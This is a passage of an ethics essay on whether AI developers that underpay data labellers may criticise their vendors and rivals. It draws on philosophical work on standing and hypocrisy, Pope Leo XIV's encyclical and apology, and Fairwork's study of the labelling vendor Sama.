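Outsiders can rarely see a vendor's accounts, but they can much more easily see that the accuser set the price and would like the blame to stop at the vendor. That is a good reason to check the figures. Once someone has checked them, Yaure would say there is no further need to ask about the accuser's standing.

Hypocrisy can bother people even when the blame seems accurate and mild. Yaure discusses a diner who regularly berates restaurant staff without remorse and rebukes a friend for a single outburst. Yaure considers the rebuke disproportionate because the diner treats one lapse as worse than a long habit.

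This doesn't quite settle the matter, because someone who ranks two wrongs inconsistently may have misjudged only her own. The diner may be right about the friend and too lenient with herself. Then nothing is wrong with the rebuke, yet the friend will still feel entitled to ignore it. Snedegar can explain that feeling because he distinguishes denying guilt from refusing to show remorse to a particular critic. Yaure can't easily explain it, and presents the argument as strong motivation for the view rather than proof.

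The argument doesn't explain why a vendor might resent a lecture from its client. That gap matters more between friends than it does for data workers, whose claim to better pay doesn't depend on how the vendor feels.

### Speaking in the workers' name

A critic with a bad record may be able to rely on someone else's standing. In *In Their Name*, Ray (2025) asks whether a state that keeps people poor may put them on trial for their crimes, and begins with an example about a noisy party. Rowdy's guests trespass on a neighbour's land and damage her fence. The community's elected representative, Spokesperson, suspends some of Rowdy's privileges and tells him to make amends. Spokesperson herself has little regard for the noise rules, encouraged Rowdy to throw the party, and supplied the sound system.

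Spokesperson is doing a job the community gave her, and Rowdy has to answer to the community. If she scolded him on her own account, he could tell her that she was just as bad. Ray concludes that when A holds B to account in the name of C, A's hypocrisy and complicity alone do not remove A's standing. One explanation is that a representative inherits the standing of the people represented. If all the neighbours had thrown similar parties and encouraged this one, Rowdy might have a serious complaint.

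Data workers would be ideal people to represent, since they have underpaid nobody. But Ray distinguishes acting in someone's name from acting for their sake. To act in their name, a representative needs authority to interpret their rights and must keep to a reasonable reading of what those rights require. A developer that raises the wage issue on its own initiative acts, at best, for the workers' sake.

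A developer would struggle to claim that workers have tacitly authorised it to speak for them. Ray leaves open whether a state's authority rests on consent that citizens actually gave, would give or ought to give. A developer might say that anyone earning $2 an hour would be glad for it to demand $3.50. But workers would be unlikely to accept a spokesman that didn't admit its own share of the blame, and they can speak for themselves. Kenya alone has three organisations that represent data workers, according to *Reflection AI* (2025), an article by researchers on the Fairwork project. They are Techworker Community Africa, the Data Labelers Association and the African Content Moderators Union.

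If one of these organisations voted to have the developer put the workers' wage demand to the vendor, members might still object that a firm that had profited from their low pay was unfit to speak for them. Ray answers this kind of objection by arguing that a representative can be flawed without being illegitimate. Spokesperson must answer her community's complaints about her, and the developer would have to answer the workers', but the vendor would still have to respond to the demand. The mandate would cover only the workers' message, so the developer couldn't add its own rebuke. Without a vote or something like it, Ray's argument doesn't help the developer.

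### When keeping quiet is complicity

Business ethicists have also worried about firms that say too little. Wettstein (2012), in *Silence as Complicity*, asks when companies that operate under abusive governments have a duty to put pressure on those governments. Under most international guidelines on business and human rights, a company that stays silent about an abuse it is close to risks becoming complicit in it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Legitimate human rights advocacy*.

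Donohue's *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence* describes Benedict, a board member who knows that his corporation is doing serious wrong and tells neither the board, the regulators nor the press. Benedict seems complicit even if he neither caused nor intended the wrong, though it is not obvious how saying nothing could amount to taking part. Donohue explains this by arguing that people have duties concerning one another's moral reasoning, and that anyone who fails in such a duty with regard to a wrong becomes complicit in it.

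One of these duties comes from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who argues that people ought to object when others say false or harmful things. Donohue extends the duty to what people do. It applies even if the objector expects nobody to listen, and it depends on social position, partly because objecting is riskier for some people than for others. A labeller who has signed a non-disclosure agreement and needs the next batch of tasks risks a great deal by objecting, while a developer that provides a large share of its vendor's revenue risks very little. If Donohue and Lackey are right, the buyer has one of the strongest duties to speak, and a rule requiring buyers to keep quiet would make them more complicit than they already are. Upadhyaya also reports Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's argument that silence can itself be hypocritical, so a person may lose the standing to keep quiet.

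Actions can undercut an objection, though. Donohue imagines Betsy, who drives Adam to a bank he is going to rob. By driving, she treats the robbery as acceptable. Donohue thinks she is complicit even if she spends the whole journey telling Adam why robbery is wrong, but admits that others disagree. A developer that deplores the $2 wage and then renews the contract at the same price looks a lot like Betsy, and its objection doesn't clear it of complicity. But the case for letting it speak needs only the weaker claim that objecting is better than saying nothing.

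Defenders of standing have a better reply, that objecting to something is different from blaming someone for it. Snedegar restricts only hostile blame. A developer could fulfil the duty to object by telling its vendor, without indignation, that $2 is too little and has to change. This reply succeeds, because the deliberative argument counts against a rule that silences buyers altogether, which few philosophers defend, but not against the narrower restriction. The argument still matters in practice, because a firm told that it is "in no position to talk" may not find out which kinds of criticism philosophers allow.

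### Critics who are part of the system

If involvement disqualified critics, it would be hard to know where to stop. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young considered this problem in the clothing trade, where campaigners against sweatshops had called on shoppers, city governments and universities to take responsibility for conditions in factories that other people owned. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) describes how the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which passed its specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, which used smaller factories that sent some of the sewing out to people's homes. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries.

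Young calls it structural injustice when many people and firms, pursuing their own goals within accepted rules, together leave large groups exposed to domination or deprivation while others prosper. On her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to such a process shares a responsibility to help change it, even if they neither directed it nor intended the outcome. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) explains that a shopper may do nothing wrong in buying a shirt and still have this responsibility.

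Data work connects at least as many people. Lecturers use ChatGPT to prepare classes, and someone who avoids chatbots probably still uses Google, which relies on human raters. For Young, this connection is a reason to speak up and act, so waiting for critics with no connection would be a mistake.

Her model doesn't refute Cohen, whose complaint was about people who ordered a wrong or supplied the means for it. A lecturer who opens ChatGPT has done neither. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that the model plays down guilt, such as that of the American voters who re-elected George W. Bush during the Iraq war. A developer could likewise point to the millions of users and say that everybody is responsible. Part of the answer is Young's point, taken from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, that people who are better placed to change conditions have greater obligations. The firm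 that sets the price of labelling is much better placed to do so than a student with a chatbot.

Universities show how institutions that use AI can criticise the labour conditions behind it. *Reflection AI*, by Fairwork researchers, recommends that lecturers teach students about the workers behind AI tools and that universities choose suppliers by their Fairwork scores, which run up to ten and cover pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. It encourages users to look for alternatives to firms with bad records, but it does not tell universities to give up AI before criticising it. The article cites Fairwork's finding that workers doing data tasks on microwork platforms, which offer very small paid jobs, earned an average of $2.15 an hour, and that 27 percent had experienced non-payment. These figures are just as accurate when a lecturer who uses ChatGPT presents them.

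*To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?* (Karhu, Smolander and Kasurinen, 2026) describes how 419 qualitative researchers rejected generative AI for interpretive research, partly because of the exploitation of workers in the Global South. Their refusal shows that involvement is sometimes a choice, which weakens the excuse that no one can avoid it. But the paper also cites Wheeler, who argues that leaving resistance to individual researchers isn't enough when a few corporations control the technology. Refusing may make a critic more convincing, though it does not by itself raise workers' wages.

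Researchers who pay crowd workers are in a more awkward position, because they are buyers themselves. A psychologist might recruit people on Mechanical Turk at $2 an hour, then publish a study of low pay on the platform. Amazon and the workers could fairly ask her about the rate she set and how she decided whose work to approve. The strength of her findings would still depend on her data, and Upadhyaya would add that she knows from experience, as an outsider does not, how a researcher with a small budget comes to offer $2. She would need to include that experience in the paper.

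### How the four statements fare

In statement 2 the developer accuses a rival of using underpaid labour. If the rival's labellers are underpaid, the accusation is true, and the reply "so are yours" gives nobody a reason to doubt it. The accusation would be misleading if it implied that the rival was worse than the developer. Upadhyaya would also consider it wrong, though better than silence, unless the developer were willing to discuss its own contracts.

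Statement 3, that pay is too low across the industry and the law should set a minimum, raises no difficulty. Whether it is right depends on the wages and the likely effects of the law, and under Young's model every firm in the industry has a reason to make it.

Statement 4, in which the developer admits paying too little and says what it will change, is closest to what Upadhyaya recommends. The admission still has to be accurate. If the vendor's costs are only $5 an hour, a developer that takes all the blame excuses a vendor that could have paid a living wage out of the existing price.

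The developer may make statement 1 too, and the vendor can't refute it by pointing out who is making it. But the accusation itself may be unfair. If the vendor's costs are $7.50 an hour, giving up all its profit would let it raise the wage by only 50 cents, and the price the developer pays accounts for the other dollar of the gap. The vendor should then reply that nobody could pay a wage of $3.50 at that price. It could give the same reply to a journalist or a trade union that made the same accusation.

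## The case that a firm must first admit its part and change its conduct

Both cases so far treat the developer's record as settled, although a developer can start to change it with its next contract. A developer that has kept data workers on $2 an hour may have only temporarily lost the right to blame its vendor. On this view, it regains that right by admitting its part in the low pay and ending the low pay, and it should not accuse the vendor until then.

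The view must explain why a person's conduct should affect their right to blame. Cornell and Sepinwall (2020), in *Complicity and hypocrisy*, offer an explanation while asking why a state should excuse people from laws that violate their conscience. The justification cannot be the usual one, that acting against one's conscience hurts, because giving up a project that makes one's life meaningful hurts too, and states make no exceptions for projects that have nothing to do with morality.

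Cornell and Sepinwall argue that the moral convictions a person lives by determine when she can hold others to account, and with what force. Suppose a law makes a pacifist work in an arms factory. She becomes complicit in something she believes to be wrong, and when she later condemns people who make weapons by choice, they can reply that she made weapons too. The law has weakened her standing much as hypocrisy would have, and they think this is why the state should not compel her.

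If they are right, a developer gains little by arguing that competition forced it to buy labour cheaply. The pacifist can complain that the state compelled her, but that doesn't restore her standing. Likewise, the developer can at most complain about the rules of a market in which its rivals pay no more than it does. But if standing depends on the convictions a firm lives by, a firm that starts living by better ones should be able to regain its standing.

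The pacifist seems to have kept the standing to condemn others, like Jonas, the camp commander who secretly opposed the regime. Jonas could still condemn the man who carried out his order, because Jonas's own values had not changed. Few developers are in this position, because they were not forced to sign their contracts.

### Whether a hypocrite may blame itself

The rule that wrongdoers can't blame others for the same wrong also seems to stop them from blaming themselves, which is a problem for the natural idea that a firm can regain its standing by admitting fault. In *The paradox of self-blame*, Todd and Rabern imagine Jones, who has just been caught in adultery for the third time. When asked how he feels about his failings, he says he is in no position to cast blame, since he has been known to commit adultery himself. The reply is absurd, yet it seems to follow from the rule that adulterers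 can't blame adulterers. By the same reasoning, a developer that underpays people could not blame itself for doing so, and statement 4 in the invented case would be as improper as statement 1.

The simplest solution is that people always have standing to blame themselves. Todd and Rabern offer a counterexample. Anand notices a trail of sugar in a supermarket and angrily sets off to find the careless shopper, until he sees in a mirror that the shopper is himself. He lacked the standing to be angry, just as another shopper with a leaking bag would have. A large company could easily make the same mistake. Its policy staff might denounce an anonymous labelling project and then learn from the purchasing department that their own firm had ordered it.

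Another solution is to let guilty people blame others as long as they also blame themselves. Todd and Rabern object that Jones would then gain the right to blame himself by blaming himself, and nobody can gain a right to do something just by doing it. They conclude that people should never blame themselves. On their definition, to blame someone is to stand in judgment over him and condemn him with some hostility, and a guilty person is no better placed to judge himself than to judge anyone else. They think he should instead feel guilt, which means recognising that he is blameworthy and being pained by it, and leave the hostility to other people.

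In *Two Problems of Self-Blame for Accounts of Moral Standing*, Fritz and Miller reply that the puzzle rests on too simple an idea of hypocrisy. They compare two parents. Nina cares deeply about staying calm with her child and loses her temper once, after a run of bad luck. Tina often lashes out at her children, criticises other parents for doing the same, and never blames herself. Both have broken the same norm, but only Tina is a hypocrite, so Nina is entitled to blame herself.

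Fritz and Miller accept that Tina, as things stand, lacks the standing to blame herself. This seems odd, because people usually urge hypocrites to blame themselves, and Tierney, in *Hypercrisy and Standing to Self-Blame*, holds that hypocrites have the standing to do so. Fritz and Miller answer that Tina lost her standing through a settled disposition and regains it by changing that disposition. Once she is as ready to blame herself as she is to blame others, she is no longer a hypocrite, so she already has standing when she first blames herself. A single burst of self-reproach without that change would not restore her standing.

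This solves the puzzle well enough for a company to make statement 4. Todd and Rabern's conclusion is also less of an obstacle than it looks. Without its hostility, self-blame means accepting that others may fairly blame you, which a company can do by answering questions and paying claims. A company's disposition, in Fritz and Miller's sense, would show in its routines. For example, a developer that reviews its own prices whenever it inspects a vendor's payslips is treating itself as it treats others.

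Fritz and Miller also leave room for emergencies. They think Donald Trump plausibly lacked the standing to blame the people who rioted at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, given what they see as his part in inciting them. But they think he could still permissibly condemn the riot, because silence could have had terrible consequences. Likewise, a developer that finds a vendor holding workers' passports should denounce the vendor at once and discuss its own prices later.

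### When a confession is too cheap

If an admission restores a firm's standing to blame others, the firm could seemingly regain that standing just by issuing a press release. Todd and Rabern quote the philosopher Eduardo Rivera-López, who thinks that no admission restores standing, however sincere. They take no official position, but they suggest that standing might return once a person has felt enough guilt for long enough and has resolved to do better, at which point she would be a former violator of the norm.

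A firm can become a former violator only by stopping the violation. In the invented case, the worker gets $2 of the developer's $10 and needs $3.50 for a living wage. The developer might do four things, which differ a good deal in cost.

The developer could disclose who its vendor is, what it pays the vendor and what the workers receive. This would let outsiders check the developer's other claims about the work, though it would not raise wages.

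The firm could pay $11.50, on terms that require the extra $1.50 to go to the workers. This would raise their future pay without making up for what they were paid in the past.

The developer could also compensate workers for past underpayment. Suppose 500 people each worked 2,000 hours on its projects last year, and each earned $3,000 less than a living wage. The total shortfall is $1.5 million, or $1.50 an hour, on work for which the vendor billed the developer $10 million. With other costs of $7.50 an hour, the vendor could have covered 50 cents of the hourly shortfall without raising its price. The other dollar had to come from the developer, so its share of the back pay would be $1 million.

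Finally, it could accept rules that it cannot drop when money is tight, such as a wage clause that a union can enforce or a law backed by inspectors. Without such rules, the developer can announce a raise in May and withdraw it in September. Accepting them is also the best evidence of the disposition that Fritz and Miller ask for, because it gives other people the means to hold the firm to account.

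Demanding all four before a firm may criticise anyone would be too strict, because meeting them could take years and the delay would not help the workers. A more sensible condition is that a firm should first admit and correct the kind of fault it condemns. A developer that wants to denounce a $2 wage needs to have dealt with that wage, but it need not have solved every problem that content moderators face. Cornell and Sepinwall's phrase "with what force" allows for degrees. A developer that has published its prices but not yet raised them can criticise its vendor more forcefully than one that has done nothing, though less forcefully than one that has raised them.

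Firms can also confess too much. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen calls people hypercrites if they blame themselves more severely than they blame others. In his example, Adrian berates himself for stealing $10 from a rich person, but only mildly disapproves when Beth takes everything a poor person owns. Philosophers disagree about whether Adrian still has the right to blame Beth. A developer that apologised for the whole $1.50 would make a similar mistake, and the workers might lose the 50 cents that the vendor owes them.

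### A pope asks for pardon

The Catholic Church, though not a firm, gave an example of such an admission in May 2026. On 25 May Pope Leo XIV released his first encyclical, a letter setting out Church teaching, on the subject of AI. *Magnifica Humanitas* says that every quick answer from a machine depends on millions of people who do largely unseen work such as labelling data, training models and moderating content. Many of them are young people, most of them women, who work in demanding conditions for minimal wages. Leo discusses them alongside children who crush rock for rare earth elements and people whom traffickers recruit online, and says it isn't enough to celebrate innovation if it rests on "a chain of exploitation that remains deliberately hidden". He also says that anyone who tolerates trafficking becomes in some way complicit in it.

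In 1452 Pope Nicholas V gave the king of Portugal permission to reduce non-Christians to "perpetual slavery", and later popes confirmed or renewed it in 1456, 1481 and 1514, according to the Associated Press report *Pope Leo XIV makes historic apology for Vatican's role in legitimizing slavery* (Winfield and Santalucia, 2026). No pope explicitly condemned slavery until Leo XIII did so in 1888. In 1985 John Paul II asked Africans to forgive the Christians who had joined in the slave trade, but his apology did not cover the popes. Leo XIV included the papacy in his apology, writing that Rome had at times legitimised the enslavement of "infidels" and that the Church had been slow to denounce slavery. He asked for pardon in the Church's name.

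The historian Anthea Butler told reporters that Leo had to acknowledge and atone for the Church's complicity to speak credibly about "technological enslavement". Christopher Kellerman, a Jesuit priest who has written a history of the Church and slavery, thought the admission had strengthened the Church's moral credibility. The anti-trafficking lawyer Yuriy Tykhovlis goes further and argues in *Magnifica Humanitas and the Organic Evolution of Catholic Social Teaching* that the encyclical's authority to address digital exploitation rests on Leo's willingness to confront the Church's failures.

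Butler and Kellerman were talking about credibility, which is slightly different from standing. A critic has credibility if people are inclined to believe her and act on what she says, and she can lack it even when she has the right to speak. A firm probably needs credibility more than standing, since a government that doubts a developer's motives may ignore sound wage figures.

Leo condemns modern slavery in paragraph 174, asks for pardon in 176 and calls for the denunciation of trafficking in 177. So a firm that must admit its part "first" need not stay silent for months. A developer could disclose the price it pays its vendor and accuse that vendor in the same statement, as long as the accusation depended on the disclosure.

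Leo requires more of the Church than an apology. In an earlier chapter, he says that it must apply its social teaching to itself, and that justice for victims of abuse within the Church includes acknowledging the harm, making just reparation and preventing a repetition. Only then can it bear "credible witness" to the rest of society. On slavery, the Church has acknowledged the harm but made little reparation. The Community Voice (2026) reports that the Global Circle for Reparations and Healing, a coalition of African and African-descended leaders, took a list of demands to the Vatican in 2022. Leo gave the coalition the recognition and apology it wanted in an official papal document, but he did not commit the Church to reparations. The Vatican repudiated the theory behind the old decrees in 2023 but has still not formally rescinded them.

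Many who welcomed Pope Leo's apology for slavery complained that it needed to be followed by action. Barbara Spears, president of the National Black Sisters' Conference, told the National Catholic Reporter that "words are empty without actions". Bryan Massingale, a theologian at Fordham University, also objected to the confession itself, because Leo had not mentioned that the slavery was racial. In JURIST's *After Pope Leo's Slavery Apology, the Harder Reckoning Begins* (2026), the Ghanaian law graduate Cecilia Akoko Attiogbe Atayi called the apology necessary but insufficient, and suggested funding education and teaching the history honestly in Catholic schools. At a Georgetown University discussion in November, described in The Catholic Register's *Panelists see pope's apology on slavery as a call to action*, the journalist Rachel Swarns took Leo to mean that atonement should be happening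 now.

In 1838 the Jesuits sold 272 enslaved people from their Maryland plantations to buyers in Louisiana, partly to rescue Georgetown's finances. Jesuit leaders and descendants of the people sold have since set up a foundation together, which runs scholarship programmes and works on racial healing. Timothy Kesicki, a Jesuit who was central to this effort, told the National Catholic Reporter that he wants the universities, banks and insurance companies that profited from slavery to do the same. The partnership is the most useful part for a firm to copy. Descendants helped decide what repair should involve, and a developer could ask data workers' own organisations to do the same.

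Leo's confession is only partly comparable to a developer's. The Church stopped defending slavery long ago, so Leo could confess to a past wrong, whereas a developer that apologises for a $2 wage and keeps paying it is still committing the wrong. But repair is far simpler for the developer, because the workers are alive, the vendor has their payment details, and anyone with the timesheets can calculate the shortfall.

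Leo criticises both trafficking and data labelling, but the fault he confessed closely matches only the first. Most data labelling is technically consensual and may not be slavery in the strict sense, as Hiruy Gebreegziabher, who studies modern slavery at the University of Notre Dame Australia, pointed out in National Catholic Register's *What Does ChatGPT Have to Do With Slavery?* (2026).

### What Olah admitted

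Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in his speech at the Vatican launch that every frontier AI lab, "including Anthropic", works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing (Anthropic, 2026). He listed the need to stay commercially viable and at the front of research, geopolitical pressure, and pride and ambition. He therefore asked for critics outside those incentives who would tell the labs when they were failing.

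Olah named three questions on which he thought the Church's voice was most needed. One was the duty to the global poor. He said that AI might replace human labour on a very large scale and that supporting the people it displaced would be a moral imperative, yet nobody has a mechanism for sharing the gains beyond the few wealthy countries that develop AI. The other two were what a flourishing human life would look like alongside AI, and the nature of the models, in which his team finds internal states that functionally mirror joy, fear and grief.

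He did not mention data workers, though they would have fitted his first question, since many live in poorer countries and already work for the AI industry. He also described AI systems as "made from us, from our words", which leaves out the people firms pay to rate and correct the results.

The admission still had some value. Olah named his own company and viewed it with the same suspicion as its rivals, which is roughly what Fritz and Miller ask of a critic. They also quote Benjamin Rossi's definition of a hypocrite, which includes an unwillingness to accept blame from others, and Olah was inviting blame. But he admitted only that Anthropic worked under bad incentives. He did not say whether it had ever given in to them, over labelling or anything else.

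Under the test of matching faults, Olah's speech gave Anthropic some basis for warning other labs about commercial pressure, but none for accusing a vendor over wages. He made no such accusation, so it would be unfair to call the speech hypocritical on this point. He had a few minutes at a formal event and chose subjects on which he wanted the Church's help, and leaving something out is different from denying it. Tykhovlis saw his presence as a sign that the Church wanted to work with the people who build these systems.

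### Six firms and one enquiry

The National Catholic Register asked Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the vendor Scale AI what they had done to reduce exploitation in their AI supply chains, and whether they planned to do more in response to Pope Leo's criticism. Microsoft declined to comment and the other five did not respond. Gebreegziabher told the newspaper that he knew of no big technology company that clearly takes responsibility for what happens to these workers.

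The firms' silence counts against them, because disclosure is the easiest of the four steps and the newspaper asked for little more. The silence was most awkward for Anthropic, whose co-founder had asked for outside critics less than two weeks before the article appeared.

But one unanswered enquiry is weak evidence. Press offices leave many questions unanswered, and the article does not mention how long the firms had to reply. Some have addressed the subject elsewhere, as Microsoft did in its human rights assessment, and several have written labour policies. Firms also have good reasons to be cautious. A lawyer would advise any firm in a dispute with workers, as Meta and Google have been, not to admit anything publicly that a court could use. A firm may also have promised its vendors confidentiality.

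Competition also discourages disclosure, because the first developer to publish what it pays for labelling reveals its prices to rivals while theirs stay secret. If every buyer had to publish, none would be at a disadvantage. Leo's proposals would help. He calls for more transparent supply chains, so that nobody gains a competitive advantage from hidden exploitation, and for companies and investors to adopt due diligence, which means checking for harm to workers in advance.

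These reasons excuse less than they seem to. A developer can show its contracts to an auditor or a trade union without showing them to its rivals. A lawyer's advice may justify silence about the past, but the firm can still pay workers $1.50 more next month without discussing the raise.

### The four statements in order

The developer should start with statement 4, in which it admits that it has paid too little and says what it will change. Both sides of the dispute over self-blame can accept this if the developer admits the fault plainly, without making a show of condemning itself. It has to give the $10 price and the $2 wage, promise the extra $1.50 on terms that stop the vendor from pocketing it, and say what it will do about last year's pay. If it stops at the apology, it will be in the same position as the Vatican with the Global Circle, and its critics will reasonably ask for the rest.

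A firm may accuse its vendor of underpaying workers once it has admitted its own part and begun to change its conduct. If the firm now pays the vendor more and wages have not risen, the vendor can no longer blame the price. Even then, the firm has to word the accusation carefully, because both of them underpaid the workers in the earlier period.

The developer has to wait longest before making Statement 2, the accusation against a rival. If it makes the accusation a week after leaving the same arrangement, the rival can reply that the developer has only just stopped. After a year of paying a living wage, the developer can make the accusation in good conscience and can also tell the rival how much the change cost.

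The developer may call for a legal minimum (statement 3) now, since that blames nobody in particular. But its rivals will first ask whether it already pays the minimum it wants the law to require.

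## The case that company criticism mainly protects the company

A developer might meet every condition that philosophers set on blame and still condemn low pay mainly because doing so is good for business. Sceptics therefore think the important question is how the criticism benefits the firm, not whether the firm has standing to make it. The criticism may shift blame to a vendor, attract investors and customers, or persuade a government that the industry can regulate itself.

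Criticism can protect the company even when it is accurate and sincere. In the invented case, where the developer pays the vendor $10 and the worker gets $2 of it, the developer's spokesman may quote the $2 figure correctly and be upset about it. But reporters will then ask about the vendor's payroll and forget the price the developer pays. If the developer also announces a code of conduct for its suppliers, a minister may decide that a law can wait, and a year later the worker could still be earning $2.

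The best-documented example is Sama, which labelled disturbing text for OpenAI. Long before that contract, it had presented itself as the decent alternative to ordinary outsourcing.

### A company built on a criticism

Leila Janah founded Sama, then called Samasource, as a non-profit in 2008. She complained that outsourcing had "generated billions of dollars for a few wealthy businessmen" (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023, *The poverty of ethical AI*), and she wanted it to earn a little more for the world's poorest people. Her approach, which became known as impact sourcing, was to hire disadvantaged people for outsourced digital work. Sama promised them a living wage and a first step towards better jobs, and advertised that workers' earnings rose 3.6 times on average when they joined.

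The promise brought in money. Vota (2026), a writer on technology and development who once recommended the model, reports in the retrospective *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* that the Rockefeller Foundation gave about $1.6 million for Sama's work in Kenya between 2009 and 2015. After Sama became a for-profit company, investors put in $14.8 million and then another $70 million.

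Buyers of the work cared less about social impact. Clients told researchers that it was "the cherry on top", Vota recalls. One Sama employee told Muldoon and colleagues that the mission had helped persuade investors, but that its effect on clients was "more hit and miss". It could even put customers off, because some may assume that impact sourcing means poorer quality. So the sceptics are right that Sama's criticism of its industry was a business asset, though it seems to have worked better on donors, investors and senior recruits than on the firms that ordered the labelling.

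### What researchers found at three centres

Sama's senior managers invited Muldoon and colleagues, who work on the Fairwork project, to study the company. In April and May 2023 the researchers visited two centres in Nairobi and one in Gulu, in northern Uganda. They watched people work, read internal documents and held 46 interviews with workers and managers. Sama arranged most of the interviews in its own meeting rooms, which should have favoured the company. The researchers therefore also found current and former employees without Sama's help, including moderators who had lost their jobs, and kept their identities from the managers. Some of these people had reason to resent Sama, but the researchers could check their claims about pay against payslips.

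Sama calculated a living wage every year, using a respected method that prices food, housing, schooling and other needs for a worker and family. For Kenya in 2022 it was 27,469 shillings a month, about $201. One associate, as the workers who do the labelling are called, had a payslip showing base pay of 23,805 shillings. Another earned 28,000, slightly above the living wage, and a third said that newcomers started on 20,000, 27 percent below it. In Gulu the living wage was 819,495 Ugandan shillings, about $220, and the lowest-paid workers reported earning between 620,000 and 800,000.

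Managers replied that pay reached the benchmark once they counted benefits and bonuses, and they partly blamed inflation for the gap. But a senior employee admitted that the company had some flexibility in the numbers and "likes to use that flexibility to maybe pay a little bit below". Sama's marketing presented the living wage as a minimum.

Sama's managers said that most employees probably had yearly contracts, but most workers reported contracts of one or three months, and a few had only a week. Between projects, Sama put people "on the bench", where they waited without pay, sometimes for months. Software recorded whether each person was productive or idle during a ten-hour day that included an hour of breaks. Team leaders sometimes expected people who missed their targets to stay an extra hour unpaid, or to work five or six unpaid hours on a Saturday. Refusing was risky, because about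 1,000 people were already on the bench and some 40,000 had applied for jobs.

The accounts of how managers treated women were worse. Workers said managers benched pregnant employees shortly before their due dates to avoid paying three months' leave, and one said it had happened to friends of hers "5, 6 or 7 times". Interviewees also said male managers offered women jobs in return for sex. The researchers did not measure how common these practices were, but workers at different centres told similar stories.

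Sama was still one of the better employers in its sector, according to people who had worked for its competitors. A manager estimated that it paid 10 to 15 percent above the market rate, and an earlier randomised trial found that training and a job there raised earnings. CloudFactory, another vendor, also sells impact sourcing, but Muldoon and colleagues studied only Sama, so their findings are not evidence of whether CloudFactory does any better. Such comparisons will tend to be unfair to firms with an ethical reputation, because a vendor that has never claimed to be ethical has little reason to let researchers in.

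### Why a well-meaning vendor might underpay

Muldoon and colleagues blame competition more than bad intentions. Buyers can move labelling from one continent to another to save a little on each item. A vendor that offers higher wages and longer contracts has to charge more or leave less for its investors, who may expect to triple their money in about six years.

Suppose two vendors each have costs of $7.50 an hour besides wages. One pays workers $2 an hour and can break even at a price of $9.50, while the other pays $3.50 and needs $11. The better-paying vendor's bid is 16 percent higher for the same labels, so it will lose the contract unless the buyer cares about wages.

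Clients also influenced how Sama treated its staff. In 2019 Daniel Motaung tried to unionise moderators of Facebook content, and Sama dismissed him. According to Vota, his dismissal letter said he had put the company's relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. Workers who complained of tiredness in 2023 were similarly warned that "if the client pulls out you are out of a job".

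This argument explains low wages and some of the insecurity. It doesn't explain why managers demanded sex from job applicants, which saved no client any money. Nor does it show that decent treatment is impossible. Muldoon and colleagues think that organised workers, campaigners or regulators can resist market pressure, and that Sama had some room to improve because two of its later investors were willing to accept lower margins.

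### Sama's reply, and its end

Sama changed its practices in response to the score of 0 out of 10 that Fairwork gave it in August 2023. By December, Sama had raised every associate's pay to a living wage before bonuses, made 12 months the standard contract, and stopped using screen-monitoring software. It also set up systems to end unpaid overtime and began a campaign against sexual harassment. Some of the workers the researchers had interviewed confirmed the changes, and Fairwork raised the score to 5.

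Sama continued to market itself by comparison with other companies. After Meta bought 49 percent of the vendor Scale AI in 2025, Sama described itself on its website as the "trusted, independent leader" in responsible AI data. Yet Sama depended heavily on Meta, which had been its client since 2017.

A 2026 report revealed that Sama's annotators in Nairobi had to review footage from Meta's smart glasses, including bathroom visits and bank card details (HapaKenya, 2026). Meta ended the contract, and on 16 April Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people (WHIO). Sama promised counselling and help with the transition, and said it would maintain its standards in "responsible AI" (TechCabal, *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*). On 9 November TIME (2026) reported that Sama was liquidating.

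The Slop, a little-known news site, quotes Meta as saying that it stopped working with Sama "because they don't meet our standards". If the quotation is accurate, Meta made a version of statement 1, in which a buyer accuses its vendor. Meta may well have been right about Sama, and the standards it meant may have concerned privacy rather than labour. But Meta implied that the fault lay in Nairobi, although the footage came from Meta's product, and the annotators suffered the consequences.

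The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation that works on technology in Africa, made much the same complaint in the case of Meta's former moderators, some of whom are suing both firms. It argued that outsourcing leaves workers pursuing a contractor while the company that benefits stands back (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*). That is a greater problem when the contractor is in liquidation.

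### Whether a company can mean what it says

In *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) reject the sceptics' common claim that a company cannot be sincere because it has no feelings. They note that a company can have goals its members don't share. A board member who loves rivers may vote to weaken an environmental policy because she reasons from the company's priorities, which put profit first. Her vote makes the weaker policy the company's own, and staff will follow it whatever they privately think. Björnsson and Hess argue that if such commitments are equivalent to beliefs and desires, companies can also have the equivalent of guilt and indignation.

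They identify indignation and guilt by what each leads people to do. An indignant person believes someone else is to blame for a wrong and is ready to rebuke them or stop cooperating with them. This readiness fades if the wrongdoer shows guilt and a willingness to change, and grows if not. Someone who feels guilty accepts responsibility, puts up with others' blame, compensates victims and tries to reform. In both cases, the wrong itself must prompt at least part of the reaction, without any calculation of what that part will achieve.

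In Björnsson and Hess's example, a competitor accuses Acme, which makes industrial chemicals, of polluting a river. Acme investigates, and its board votes to accept that the company is responsible. The company then reprimands the managers in charge, changes its methods and starts an expensive clean-up, because its policy is to put right any harm it causes. Perhaps it first adopted that policy to protect its image, but they point out that human guilt may also have evolved because it was useful. Acme could do all this even if every employee privately thought the accusation was false.

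Some philosophers doubt that anything without experiences can feel guilt. Björnsson and Hess reply that the feeling matters to morality because it keeps attention on the wrong and motivates people to put it right, and a company can do both through policies, training and penalties. Others say that guilt has to hurt, and Björnsson and Hess answer that a company trying to change its values faces disruptive conflict with its old habits, which it wants to avoid much as a person wants to avoid pain. They admit that some readers will find their conclusion odd enough to reject the whole approach.

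Joel Bakan raised a more practical objection, arguing that many existing companies fit the profile of a psychopath. A company might be capable of the equivalent of guilt and still not have it. Björnsson and Hess themselves say that nobody would be surprised if Acme weakened its environmental commitment once it became very expensive.

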